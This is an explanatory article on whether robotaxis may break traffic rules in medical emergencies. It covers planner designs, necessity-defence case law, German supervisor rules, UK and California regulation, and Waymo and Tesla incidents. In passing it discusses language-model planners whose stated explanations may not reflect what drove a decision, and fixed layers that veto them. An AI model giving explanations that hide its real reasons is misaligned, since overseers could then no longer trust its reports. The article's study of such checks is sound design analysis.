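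Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the controller in simulation on 150 scenarios recorded by Waymo. It made a new plan ten times a second, taking a median of 28 milliseconds to calculate each one. It complied with the safety and traffic rules 93.6% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the recorded human drivers and about 92% for two simpler planners. For red lights alone, the controller complied 98.1% of the time and the humans 97.8%. These percentages count moments when a rule does not apply as compliance, so they are useful for comparing drivers but are a poor measure of how safe any of them is.

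The controller also had some poor results that are not visible in the average. It did worse than the humans at obeying speed limits and staying on the road, mostly in the scenarios where it strayed furthest from the human's path. Twelve of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no term of their own in its calculations.

The researchers also tested whether the tiers made a difference, and found that unequal penalties worked better than equal ones, even when the equal ones were all set to the highest level. The shortfall against human drivers was 0.04 percentage points with tiered weights, 0.91 with equal weights, and 1.03 with every weight at the highest level.

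Still, Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their tiers only bias the controller towards the more important rules, so a large enough gain in a lower tier can outweigh a breach in a higher one. How the rules trade off can also be hard to see. The controller is designed to keep 3 metres from other road users, and by its formulas, coming 1 cm closer adds about the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 7 km/h for the same moment. Probably no one chose that rate deliberately, because it follows from the weights, the squaring and the different units.

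Sharing penalties within a tier also means that, at each moment, the controller penalises only the worst breach in that tier. A car already 4 metres further from its planned route than allowed could, in principle, cross the line at a red light at 16 km/h with no extra penalty in that tier.

### The red light, scored both ways

Suppose the light in the standard case will stay red for another 60 seconds. The robotaxi can wait. It can also stop, check and creep across, which takes 10 seconds, or drive straight through at 50 km/h and lose no time.

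By the earlier estimate, creeping across adds 0.25 deaths per 100,000 crossings. Assuming again that someone is approaching during one crossing in 20, driving through at speed would add 10 deaths per 100,000 crossings if the car hits one in 100 of these people and one in five collisions is fatal.

In a hypothetical strict ranking, any risk below 1 death per 100,000 falls in the lowest band, and delay goes up one band every 10 seconds.

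| Plan | Collision risk | Red-light breach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Creep across | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Drive through | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If the software ranks collision risk first, the red light second and delay third, the car waits. If delay comes second and the red light third, the car creeps across. As long as collision risk comes first, it never drives through at speed. The risk bands matter as much as the order. If the software compared exact risks instead, the car would wait under both orders, because the risk is 0 for waiting and 0.25 for creeping.

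A cost function needs a common unit, which here can be deaths per 100,000 crossings:

cost = crash deaths + penalty for the breach + (harm per second of delay × seconds)

Suppose the penalty for breaking the rule, not counting any crash, is 2 for creeping and 6 for driving through. The harm from delay depends on the patient. By the earlier estimates, a one-minute delay causes 14 deaths per 100,000 patients with confirmed heart attacks and 300 per 100,000 patients who are certainly in shock. For patients who report chest pain, it causes 0.7 deaths per 100,000 if only one in 20 reports is a heart attack.

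| Passenger | Wait | Creep across | Drive through | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, one in 20 real | 0.7 | 2.4 | 16 | Wait |
| Confirmed heart attack | 14 | 4.6 | 16 | Creep across |
| Heart attack with shock | 300 | 52 | 16 | Drive through |

The strict ranking gives the same answer for all three passengers, while the cost function gives a different answer for each. The strict ranking is too rigid here. If the red light ranks above delay, the car makes even the patient in shock wait a minute at a nearly empty junction. Ranking delay higher would make the car cross on red to save ten seconds for someone with a sprained ankle, unless the delay rule applied only to serious emergencies.

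The cost function has the opposite fault. For the patient in shock, it sends the car through the red light at 50 km/h, which saves ten seconds but carries 40 times the crash risk of creeping across. That minimises expected deaths, but the people crossing the road bear most of the extra risk, and the choice depends on a diagnosis that the car cannot make. If the passenger turned out to have indigestion, the extra risk would have brought no medical benefit.

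A limit on the risk to other people, of the kind used for sharing risk, would rule out driving through at speed regardless of the weights. The software could then use the cost function to choose between waiting and creeping. In the standard case, where the man's heart attack is unconfirmed, it would choose to wait. That result depends heavily on the penalty of 2 for breaking the rule. Without the penalty, the cost of creeping would be less than 0.4, and the car would cross.

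### Breaches that better planning would avoid

Some conflicts between rules arise only because the car did not plan far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck on a German motorway as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the car plans only 2 seconds ahead, its plan looks lawful until it is too close to the sign to get back into the right-hand lane. Even a perfect ranking of the rules could then only pick the least bad option.

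Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how likely each position on the road was to lead to a later rule breach. With a sign at 300 metres, its scores for the left-hand lane began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that only checked the rule directly. Part of this improvement may come from better information, because the network received the distance to signs up to 100 metres away, while the other planner could detect them only within 50 metres. The researchers mapped the scores but did not count how many breaches the network prevented.

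The planners by Halder, Hajieghrary and their colleagues plan 3 seconds ahead, which is about 42 metres at 50 km/h. The hospital is 10 km away, so any effect of arriving sooner on the man's survival falls far outside that window. Another part of the software would have to convert medical urgency into something the planners can use, such as a penalty for each second of delay.

Software that looks further ahead could also avoid some breaches. If a light 200 metres away will turn green in 20 seconds, a car that slows to 36 km/h will reach it as it changes and won't have to stop. At 50 km/h, the car would arrive about 6 seconds early and have to either wait or run the red light.

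### Writing the exception into the rule

Engineers can also write an exception into the rule itself, so that no ranking is needed. Manas and Paschke distinguish an exception, where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where a driver simply breaks it. German law lets drivers make way for emergency vehicles, so they add an alternative to the red-light formula, using ∨ for "or":

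G((at junction ∧ light is red) ⇒ ((before stop line ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority vehicle behind ∧ crosses stop line)))

A car that moves over the line to let an ambulance past now satisfies the rule. For the sick passenger, engineers could add another alternative:

(emergency confirmed ∧ has stopped ∧ junction is clear ∧ crosses slowly)

The car can measure whether it has stopped and how fast it is crossing, and it can estimate whether the junction is clear. The condition "emergency confirmed" has to come from outside the driving software, probably from an emergency dispatcher who has spoken to the passenger. Adding this exception to a company's formula does not settle whether the law would allow it.

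An exception like this also lets an investigator tell a justified breach from an ordinary one after the event. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, simulated this using the rules for junctions in Britain's Highway Code. A monitor, standing in for a traffic camera, records a potential violation when a vehicle moves through a red light. A second program, the validator, then checks whether the vehicle had permission, so an ordinary car gets a penalty but an ambulance does not.

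Sartor and colleagues mention a driver who avoids a speeding fine by explaining that he was handling a medical emergency, but their simulation does not include that case. Its only exception depends on the type of vehicle, so a robotaxi with a dying passenger would count as an ordinary car and be penalized. An exception for the passenger's condition would be easy to code, but proving afterwards that it applied would require evidence, such as a recording of the emergency call.

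Written exceptions are easy to inspect, but rules and circumstances combine in too many ways to list. For example, an exception for crossing on red does not cover mounting a kerb to get around a blocked lane on the same trip. This is one reason Halder and colleagues prefer to resolve conflicts while the car is driving.

### Treating a clash of values as a clash of goals

Designers can look for these conflicts before the car is on the road. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) defines a conflict as a situation where, given what the vehicle believes, no option clearly serves its goals better than the others. The paper represents moral and social values as an imagined second agent whose goals are the vehicle's obligations to other people. At the red light, the vehicle's goal is to reach the hospital and the imagined agent's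 goal is to keep cross traffic safe. Engineers can then analyse a clash of values with the same tools they use for two cars trying to enter the same narrow road.

This analysis suggests that a conflict can be removed by changing the car's beliefs, available actions or goals. If the car wrongly believes that a minute's delay matters, a call to a dispatcher may correct it. If it can only wait or cross on red, equipment that requests a green light adds a third option. If its goal is to arrive as early as possible, the operator could relax that to arriving before the heart team is ready.

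Rakow and colleagues also propose limiting which conflicts a vehicle may resolve alone. Engineers already limit where and when an automated vehicle can drive. The new limits would specify which goals it may sacrifice and when it must hand the decision to someone else. In their example, a car on a motorway may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic on its own, but the driver has capped extra travel time at 20%. If the car is 85% confident that it will exceed that cap, it must ask for a decision.

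The same approach could work for a medical trip. Once a dispatcher confirmed the emergency, the robotaxi could give up comfort and use more energy without asking anyone. It would have to ask a person before running a red light, and wait at the line if no answer came in time. Priorities could also change with the trip. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same researchers, suggests that safety might always come before comfort, while punctuality might outrank saving fuel on only some trips.

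So far this is a design proposal with worked examples, and Rakow and colleagues have not tested it on a vehicle. A vehicle can always disregard the imagined agent, and they do not know how often it could do so before people should stop calling the vehicle aligned with their values.

### Language models that reason case by case

A language model could handle some cases that no rule covers. It can read a traffic law, a passenger's words and a description of the road, and suggest what to do. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and instructions and produces driving actions directly. If the man says that his chest hurts and his arm has gone numb, such a model could infer that he needs a hospital, even if no engineer had written a rule for that phrase.

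Manas, Keser and Knoll describe an early system by Cai and colleagues in which one part of the software finds the traffic laws that apply and a language model interprets them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system retrieves the relevant law and uses the model to determine that the car should stop. The system also explains its decisions in plain language, such as that the car is waiting because a sign prohibits turning right on red. With a different collection of laws, the same model could be used in another country.

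The survey warns that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions, and that engineers cannot yet formally verify them. Models have improved greatly since then, but even a low error rate matters across a fleet. At Waymo's 51,000 rides a day in California, one emergency in every 10,000 rides would mean about 1,900 a year. A model that misjudged 1% of them would get about 19 wrong, not counting any false alarms it treated as real.

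A driving model should make the same decision when the facts are the same. A tester could describe the same emergency at a red light in a hundred ways, with a passenger who is calm, frightened or apologetic about making a fuss, and count how often the decision changes. The apologetic passenger is the most important case to test, since people having heart attacks often play down their symptoms. If a model makes its usual decision 95% of the time, independently at each light, it would treat five identical lights on a trip the same way only about 77% of the time.

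Inconsistency would also help liars, who could try different stories until one made the car hurry and then post the wording online. If a written exception requires a dispatcher's confirmation, a false story alone won't make the car hurry.

A model can be consistent and still wrong, for instance if it always extends an ambulance's right to cross on red to any vehicle carrying a sick person. Tests therefore need cases with known answers, including some where the exception nearly applies. Trolley problems are a poor substitute because they leave out uncertainty. A model might answer them thoughtfully and still misjudge whether saving one minute justifies crossing on red.

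A model's explanation is more generated text, and it may not describe what produced the decision. If the explanation for crossing a junction is that it was empty, a tester can add a cyclist to the scene and run it again. If the car still crosses, the empty junction was not the real reason. The tester can also change something that should be irrelevant, such as the passenger's accent. If the decision changes and the explanation doesn't mention the accent, the explanation omits a factor that affected the decision.

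Decisions are easier to investigate when the planner uses fixed rules. Every tenth of a second, the controller by Hajieghrary and colleagues records how far its plan strays from each rule it uses. Those numbers come from the calculation that chose the plan, so an investigator does not have to trust a separate account of the choice. But they are harder for a passenger to understand than an explanation in words, and they do not explain why the rules have the weights they do.

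### A model that proposes and a layer that can refuse

Engineers can combine the two approaches by letting a model suggest a plan that a simpler, fixed program can reject. Parts of this arrangement already exist in research. In the system by Huang and colleagues, a conventional planner discards any path that would cause a collision or that the car could not physically follow, and a learned network helps choose among the rest. Manas, Keser and Knoll describe monitors that check a planned path against formal traffic rules before the car follows it. Researchers have proved mathematically that some of these monitors apply their rules correctly.

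In the standard case, the language model would process the man's complaint and propose driving to the hospital. A dispatcher would confirm the emergency. At the red light, the model might propose crossing slowly, and the fixed layer would check that the car had stopped, that the junction was clear and that the risk to others was below the ceiling. If any check failed, the car would wait, regardless of the model's argument for crossing.

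The fixed layer catches dangerous proposals but not missed opportunities to help. If the model mistakes the man's symptoms for indigestion and continues to his original address, it breaks no traffic rule, so the layer has nothing to reject. The layer also uses the same sensors as the model, so both may miss a cyclist without lights. These failures would need separate safeguards, such as a rule that connects passengers to a person whenever they mention chest pain.

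This design also requires someone to set priorities. If the fixed layer rejects every breach of traffic law, the car will always wait at the red light, however good the model's reasoning is. If the layer allows some breaches, someone has to specify which ones and under what conditions.

Halder and colleagues suggest that a safety operator or an automated checker should approve each deliberate breach, and that without approval the car should make a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. Human approval may come too late at a junction. Waymo's staff typically answer within 60 seconds, and by then the light in the example would be green. A fleet operator that wanted a person to decide would have to get approval at the start of the emergency for specific breaches on that trip, such as creeping across empty junctions but never driving through them at speed.

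## When the law excuses breaking a traffic rule

An operator can approve a breach of traffic law in advance, but that does not make the breach lawful. Human drivers who break a rule to prevent a greater harm can plead necessity, a defence under which a court may acquit them. Judges apply it sparingly, and they developed it mostly for people who had to decide on the spot.

### What a human driver has to show

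Countries word the defence differently, but most versions have the same three requirements. The danger must be imminent, so an illness that could get worse next week does not excuse speeding today. There must be no lawful way to avert the danger. The harm the driver risks must be in proportion to the harm he is trying to prevent, which can allow him to speed on a clear road to save a life but not to drive through a crowd.

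In the South African case *S v Pretorius*, a father exceeded the speed limit while taking his child to hospital, believing that the child was in mortal danger. The court set aside his conviction. It held that the State had to rule out any reasonable possibility that he had acted out of necessity, so he did not have to prove that he had. This burden of proof matters a great deal because nobody can prove afterwards that the child would have died if the father had kept to the speed limit.

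English courts have been stricter. In *R v Cole* (1994), a man robbed two building societies to repay his debts, and his defence failed because the danger he relied on was not immediate enough. In *R v Quayle* (2005), the defence failed for people who had grown or kept cannabis to treat pain, partly because they could have used legal painkillers. The legal painkillers had worse side effects, but the court did not think the difference amounted to a serious injury. So a lawful alternative can defeat the defence even if it leaves the person somewhat worse off than breaking the law would.

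*Buckoke v Greater London Council* (1971), a case about fire engines, is the most awkward English case for a robotaxi at a red light. Lord Denning imagined a fire engine driver at a red light who sees a man at the upstairs window of a burning house 200 yards ahead, with the road clear in every direction. The lawyers on both sides told Lord Denning that necessity would be no defence if the driver crossed. He accepted this but added that such a driver should be congratulated rather than prosecuted.

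English law has become more lenient since then. In *R v Willer* (1986), the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had driven onto a pavement to escape a gang. Prosecutors can also decline to prosecute someone who acted reasonably, so a parent who speeds to hospital may never go to court. But an operator could hardly base a fleet policy on the hope of avoiding prosecution.

### Justifications and excuses

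Lawyers divide defences into justifications and excuses. A justified act is not wrong in the circumstances, as when someone breaks down a stranger's door to escape a fire. An excused act is still wrong, but the person is not to blame, as when a bank clerk hands over money at gunpoint.

The difference between a justification and an excuse affects anyone who helps. Other people may assist with a justified act, but an excuse covers only the person who was under pressure. If the law merely excuses a frightened father for speeding, that excuse does not cover a calm friend who directs him by phone. Remote staff who helped a robotaxi to speed would be in the friend's position, so they would need a justification.

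Courts have not settled what kind of defence necessity is. Some treat it as an excuse that applies when an emergency overwhelms a person's will. But English judges have also allowed it for a doctor treating a patient who cannot consent, and that excuse does not fit a doctor who has weighed up the treatment.

### Why ambulances do not need the defence

Ambulance crews rarely have to plead necessity, because legislation exempts them from some traffic rules. In California, an authorised emergency vehicle answering an emergency call may ignore speed limits and red lights if it shows a red warning lamp and sounds its siren as reasonably necessary, but its driver must still have due regard for everyone's safety. German rescue vehicles are exempt when only the greatest haste will save a life or prevent serious harm to someone's health. In Britain, Lord Denning's fire engine driver would have committed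 an offence by passing a red light, but an emergency vehicle may now treat one roughly as a give-way sign.

These exemptions settle in advance most of what a court would otherwise examine afterwards. The legislature has decided which vehicles qualify, and other road users know to expect them. A private car normally gets no such exemption, even if a passenger is dying.

Germany has extended the same approach to vehicles without drivers. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), a committee report on the country's autonomous driving bill, contains a section that lets autonomous vehicles in the rescue services depart from the usual technical and operating rules. The vehicle must be intended for public duties and built or equipped for them, its operator must take due account of public safety, and any departure must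 go no further than strictly necessary. A driverless ambulance could qualify, but a robotaxi carrying a sick passenger would not, because it was not built or equipped for public duties.

### The defence in the standard case

English courts ask what the defendant reasonably believed. If a human taxi driver were carrying the man with chest pain, the danger would therefore probably count as imminent, even if the pain turned out to be indigestion.

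An operator has a slightly weaker defence than the taxi driver because it has statistics. If it knows that only one in 20 passengers who report chest pain is having a heart attack, it can't claim to have believed that this passenger probably was. That should not defeat the defence, since a 5% chance of a heart attack is itself a serious danger. But a dispatcher's assessment of the man's symptoms would make the defence much stronger.

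The lack of a lawful alternative is harder to show. If an ambulance is eight minutes away, waiting is lawful and probably better for the patient, so the defence fails. If the ambulance is half an hour away, he should go by car, but the car can drive him there at the speed limit. Only the extra speed needs defending, and by the earlier estimate it saves about one confirmed heart attack patient in 3,600. A prosecutor could argue, as in *Quayle*, that the lawful option was nearly as good. The defence could reply that the slower drive risks death rather than a side effect, and that no one could know in advance whether this patient was the one speeding would save. Courts would probably accept that reply more readily from a father than from a company.

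German criminal law requires that the interest someone protects substantially outweigh the one they harm. By the earlier estimates, speeding for passengers with chest pain saves between two and 140 times as many lives as it takes, and crossing the empty junction saves nearly three times as many as it takes. The wrong-way shortcut takes far more lives than it saves, so it fails any test of proportionality.

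A German court might not reason from such totals. Many criminal lawyers in that tradition base necessity on solidarity and reject the idea that it is about producing the best overall result. They hold that people owe strangers in serious trouble a limited amount of help and must therefore put up with small intrusions. On this view, a critically ill passenger's interest can outweigh the general interest in road safety, and speeding that endangers no specific person can be justified. It is no longer justified once the car endangers the life of an identifiable cyclist, because solidarity does not require her to take that risk for the passenger, however many people the policy saves elsewhere.

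On that basis, the robotaxi could be permitted to speed modestly on a clear road or creep across a junction it has checked, provided no ambulance or other lawful measure would do. It would not be permitted to squeeze past the cyclist.

### A decision made in advance

One version of the necessity defence excuses a driver because an emergency overwhelms the driver's will. This version cannot apply to a robotaxi, because the car has no will to overwhelm and the people who program it are not panicking. If necessity were only an excuse, it could never cover a programmed violation.

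Necessity might serve as a justification even for a choice made deliberately and in advance. The best precedent is *Re A*, an English case from 2000 about conjoined twins. Surgeons expected both girls to die within about six months if they stayed joined, while separation would probably save one and would certainly kill the other. The Court of Appeal allowed the operation, and one of the judges, Lord Justice Brooke, relied on necessity. The surgeons had made a considered choice, free of the pressure of the moment, and had asked for permission first.

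However, the judges kept the decision narrow. The weaker twin was going to die soon anyway, and her body was endangering her sister. Neither is true of a pedestrian whom a hurrying robotaxi might hit. The court also had detailed medical evidence about two known patients, while a programmer writes for unknown passengers and junctions. But the robotaxi's operator mostly has to justify crossing an empty junction, which is far easier than justifying killing someone, as the surgeons had to.

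Legal scholars have usually discussed harder cases, in which the car must hit somebody. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio suggested using the law of necessity to decide how to program cars for such crashes, because people who disagree about moral principles might still agree on established legal ones. *Legal Necessity, Pareto Efficiency & Justified Killing in Autonomous Vehicle Collisions* argues that his proposal does not achieve that consensus. One reason may be that courts have been very reluctant to let anyone kill one innocent person to save several, and a utilitarian, who wants the best total result, has no reason to defer to them. There is more hope of agreement in the hospital case, because the car can help the passenger without choosing a victim.

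The necessity defence is also hard to apply at scale. In *Perka v The Queen* (1984), a Canadian judge, Brian Dickson, wrote that necessity must be "strictly controlled and scrupulously limited". A father speeds to hospital perhaps once in his life. At the rate assumed earlier, Waymo's cars in California would face about 1,900 emergencies a year, and the company would routinely rely on a defence that courts meant for exceptions. However, outsiders can examine and test a policy before anyone relies on it, which is an advantage over a father's impulse.

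An operator also has time to arrange lawful alternatives, and it may lose the defence if it doesn't. The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that many American states have drawn on, denies the defence to people who carelessly brought about the emergency if they are charged with an offence of carelessness. An operator did not cause the man's heart attack, but if it never set up a way to reach emergency dispatchers quickly, it is partly responsible for having no better option than speeding.

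Another question is who would be prosecuted. The passenger asked for help but did not drive, and the remote assistant may only have passed on a message. The company wrote the policy, and in many places it is legally responsible for the car. In *United States v Holmes* (1842), a case about sailors who threw 14 passengers out of an overloaded lifeboat, the judge told the jury that carriers still owe their passengers care in an emergency. That supports a strong duty to the sick man, but it does not help the company if the car injures a pedestrian, who is not its passenger.

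Even if the defence succeeded, she could normally still get compensation. Someone harmed by a justified act can often claim the cost from the person who benefited. In Germany, the owner of an automated car remains strictly liable for road accidents, so she would not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

### Germany's supervisor

German law comes closest to giving someone the power to approve a violation. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that Level 4 vehicles may drive in Germany in areas that the authorities have approved. Each vehicle must have a "technical supervisor" outside the car who can switch off its driving system or approve certain manoeuvres. The supervisor must be a human being, not a company, and may oversee several cars without watching any of them continuously.

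The rules on violations are in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which appears in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The Act is more than a century old, but parliament added this part in 2021. Together with section 1f, it sets out a procedure:

1. If the car could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition.
2. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them.
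3. The supervisor assesses the proposal and must approve it if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger other road users or bystanders, the car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition. So a panicked supervisor could not make the robotaxi cross a busy junction unsafely.

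The government's reasons for the law, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), give examples of what a supervisor might approve: passing a faulty traffic light stuck on red, using the oncoming lane to get around a crashed vehicle, or driving on slowly to the nearest lay-by so that passengers can get out there instead of on the hard shoulder.

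In all three, the car is stuck or has stopped in a poor place. In the standard case, by contrast, the light is working and will turn green within a minute, so the car can continue lawfully by waiting. On a natural reading, step 1 never applies, so the car proposes nothing for the supervisor to approve. The same is true of speeding, because a car can always continue at the limit. The procedure for getting a stranded car moving again therefore offers no way to get a sick passenger to hospital sooner.

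It is better suited to stopping. Once the car has reached a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the people inside immediately, and the government mentions in its reasons for the bill that this can include making an emergency call if necessary. Passengers can also deactivate the system, a power that the parliamentary committee added to the bill. The committee also expanded the definition of the minimal risk condition, which originally covered the safety of other road users and third parties, to include the safety of the vehicle's occupants. A supervisor who has to stop a car with a sick passenger therefore has a legal reason to prefer a place that an ambulance can reach easily.

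A human could still speed on the passenger's behalf by taking over the driving. A German regulation from 2025 allows a person to steer an autonomous vehicle remotely. That person would be making the driving decisions during the emergency, so the ordinary necessity defence would fit him much better than it fits a programmer. But he would have to judge a junction through cameras, over a radio link, in a car he had only just taken control of, so it seems unwise for him to break traffic rules then.

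Under German law, there would at least be good evidence. When a supervisor intervenes, the owner must store data including the car's position and speed, the commands it received from outside and when anyone approved a manoeuvre. People with claims from an accident can demand the data they need.

The wording described here dates from 2023 or earlier. Germany's upper house approved a further amending act in May 2026 (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The research service says the draft simplifies the Act's terms for Level 3 driving. Later that month, the service still named sections 1d to 1l as the rules for Level 4.

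### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain began with a public consultation in 2018. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, for instance to avoid a collision or let an emergency vehicle pass. They also asked whether it should ever exceed the speed limit or edge forward through pedestrians, putting anyone who refused to move at some risk of injury.

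The answers were split, which is unsurprising because each question covers very different situations. Someone who pictures a car pulling onto an empty pavement to make room for an ambulance will answer differently from someone who pictures a blind person walking along it.

The question about speed concerned the small margin over the limit that police already tolerate. In England, guidance generally suggests enforcement from 10% plus 2 mph above the limit, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A robotaxi travelling at 60 km/h, about 37 mph, would exceed that threshold. The tolerance is also a poor basis for a medical exception because it applies equally to drivers with no emergency.

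The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act therefore accepts that some infractions will happen, but it does not list permitted violations. Broadly, an infraction is anything that would have been an offence if a person had been driving. A human driver with a good defence would not have committed an offence, so the Act may indirectly allow for the defence of necessity.

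Much depends on the statement of safety principles that ministers must issue under the Act. They must frame it so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

"Careful and competent" could support either answer at the red light, because a careful driver would normally wait but might stop, look and go if a passenger were dying. The statement of principles would be a sensible place to settle the matter. Under the Act, a company answers to a regulator for how its vehicles drive, and the regulator can impose fines or withdraw authorisation without a criminal trial. If the principles don't cover emergencies, a company will find out whether its policy was acceptable only after using it.

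### The United Nations and California

International rules mostly leave it to individual countries to decide when breaking a traffic rule is excused. UN Regulation 157, an older regulation on automated lane keeping, requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is operating. The global regulation that a UN forum approved in June 2026 also deals with approving types of vehicle. Such approval shows that a car met common safety requirements before it went on sale, but it does not determine whether the car was legally justified in crossing a particular red light.

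Police in California used to have difficulty ticketing driverless cars because traffic tickets were written for drivers. In September 2025, San Bruno police stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them at a drink-driving checkpoint. They could not issue a ticket because nobody was at the wheel, so they contacted the company.

A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets an officer send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The notice describes the alleged violation and is not itself a fine. It matters because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues, and can restrict or suspend, the permits that driverless cars need.

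This changes where an operator would argue necessity. A human driver can explain a ticket to a judge, who will look at one trip, but a company that receives a notice has to satisfy an agency that is deciding whether its whole fleet is safe. A dispatcher's recording could explain why a car ran one red light, but the agency would also want to know how often the cars do this and what happens when the alarm is false.

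### Violations with no emergency

The way regulators treat ordinary violations gives some idea of how they would respond to an emergency policy. The clearest recent example involves school buses, which American drivers must usually stop for when children are getting on or off and the bus's red lights are flashing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta.

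By November, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, some of them after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling, and the company declined. In December, Waymo issued a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, which consisted of another software update. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

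No one was ill in these cars, so necessity was not at issue. The federal regulator treated driving past school buses as a product defect. When a human does this, only that driver gets a ticket, but when software does it, every car running that software may do the same, so the remedy applies to the whole fleet. A mistake in an emergency exception would spread just as widely.

Regulators have treated speeding similarly. In June 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information after videos from the first days of its robotaxi service in Austin appeared to show cars speeding and using the wrong lane. That autumn, the agency inquired into Tesla's fast driving profile, the one the barely conscious father used on his way to Carrollton. It asked why the software offered that style of driving at all, even though the system was Level 2 and a human was legally in charge.

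An older Tesla case is closer to the red-light case. In 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars because their software let them roll through stop signs. Engineers had designed the software to do this only when the car was moving at no more than 5.6 mph, at a junction where all traffic had to stop, with no other cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature. NHTSA still considered it a safety risk, and Tesla disabled it.

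Those conditions are much like the ones that would let a robotaxi creep across an empty junction on red. Saving a passenger's life is a far better reason than a smoother drive, and requiring a dispatcher's confirmation would mean the feature was rarely used. But a regulator would still see it as software designed to break the law. An operator that wanted the feature would be wise to get the regulator's agreement before the first emergency, as the surgeons in *Re A* got the court's agreement before they operated.

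## Passenger safety against disruption to traffic

An operator whose cars never break a traffic rule still has to decide where they should stop. If a passenger collapses, stopping at once in a traffic lane may let a passer-by reach the passenger sooner, but it also holds up the traffic behind the car, which may include an ambulance.

### Choosing a place to stop

Stopping in the lane is right if the cabin is filling with smoke, or if the passenger's heart has stopped and people nearby can start chest compressions. In most other cases it is bad for the passenger as well as for traffic. On a motorway, a driver doing 110 km/h who notices the stopped car from 100 metres away has just over three seconds to react. Traffic also queues behind the stopped car, and if the ambulance is coming from that direction, the queue can delay the passenger's treatment.

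Stopping at the kerb is usually better than stopping in traffic. Suppose the man in the standard case is waiting for an ambulance that is 8 minutes away, and the nearest free kerb space is a minute's drive away. Going there doesn't delay his care if the dispatcher gets the new location, because the ambulance could not have reached him in that minute. But free kerb space is scarce in a city, and a car that pulls into a cycle lane instead endangers cyclists rather than drivers. One San Francisco cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered when she collided with its cars in a bike lane, according to *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

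On a motorway, the choice may be between the hard shoulder and the next exit. An exit 4 km away takes 2.4 minutes to reach at 100 km/h, and leaving the motorway gets the car away from fast traffic to a place an ambulance can reach easily. For a man with chest pain, those benefits are worth the drive. For a man in cardiac arrest, the delay could reduce his chance of survival by more than a third, according to the steeper of the earlier estimates, but only if somebody on the shoulder could have started treating him immediately.

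A car with a fault has fewer options. If it has lost a camera, it may be able to creep to the kerb but not drive to an exit. Either way, it should clear any junction before it stops, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction can block traffic in four directions.

### When robotaxis block the road

The worst disruption so far came during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left about 30% of the city without electricity. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks remote staff for a check "to ensure it makes the safest choice", according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). So many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and forced other drivers to swerve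 around them. Asking for help was cautious for each car individually, but it blocked streets when the whole fleet did it at once.

SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only hundreds of cars in the city and logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but in at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car. At least three cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

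Waymo apologised and said its cars had handled 7,000 dark signals successfully. It has since adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. But it would not tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it has per remote operator. In January, it told regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" and cited trade secrets when they asked for details, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Without knowing how long the cars blocked traffic, nobody outside the company can work out how much time other people lost.

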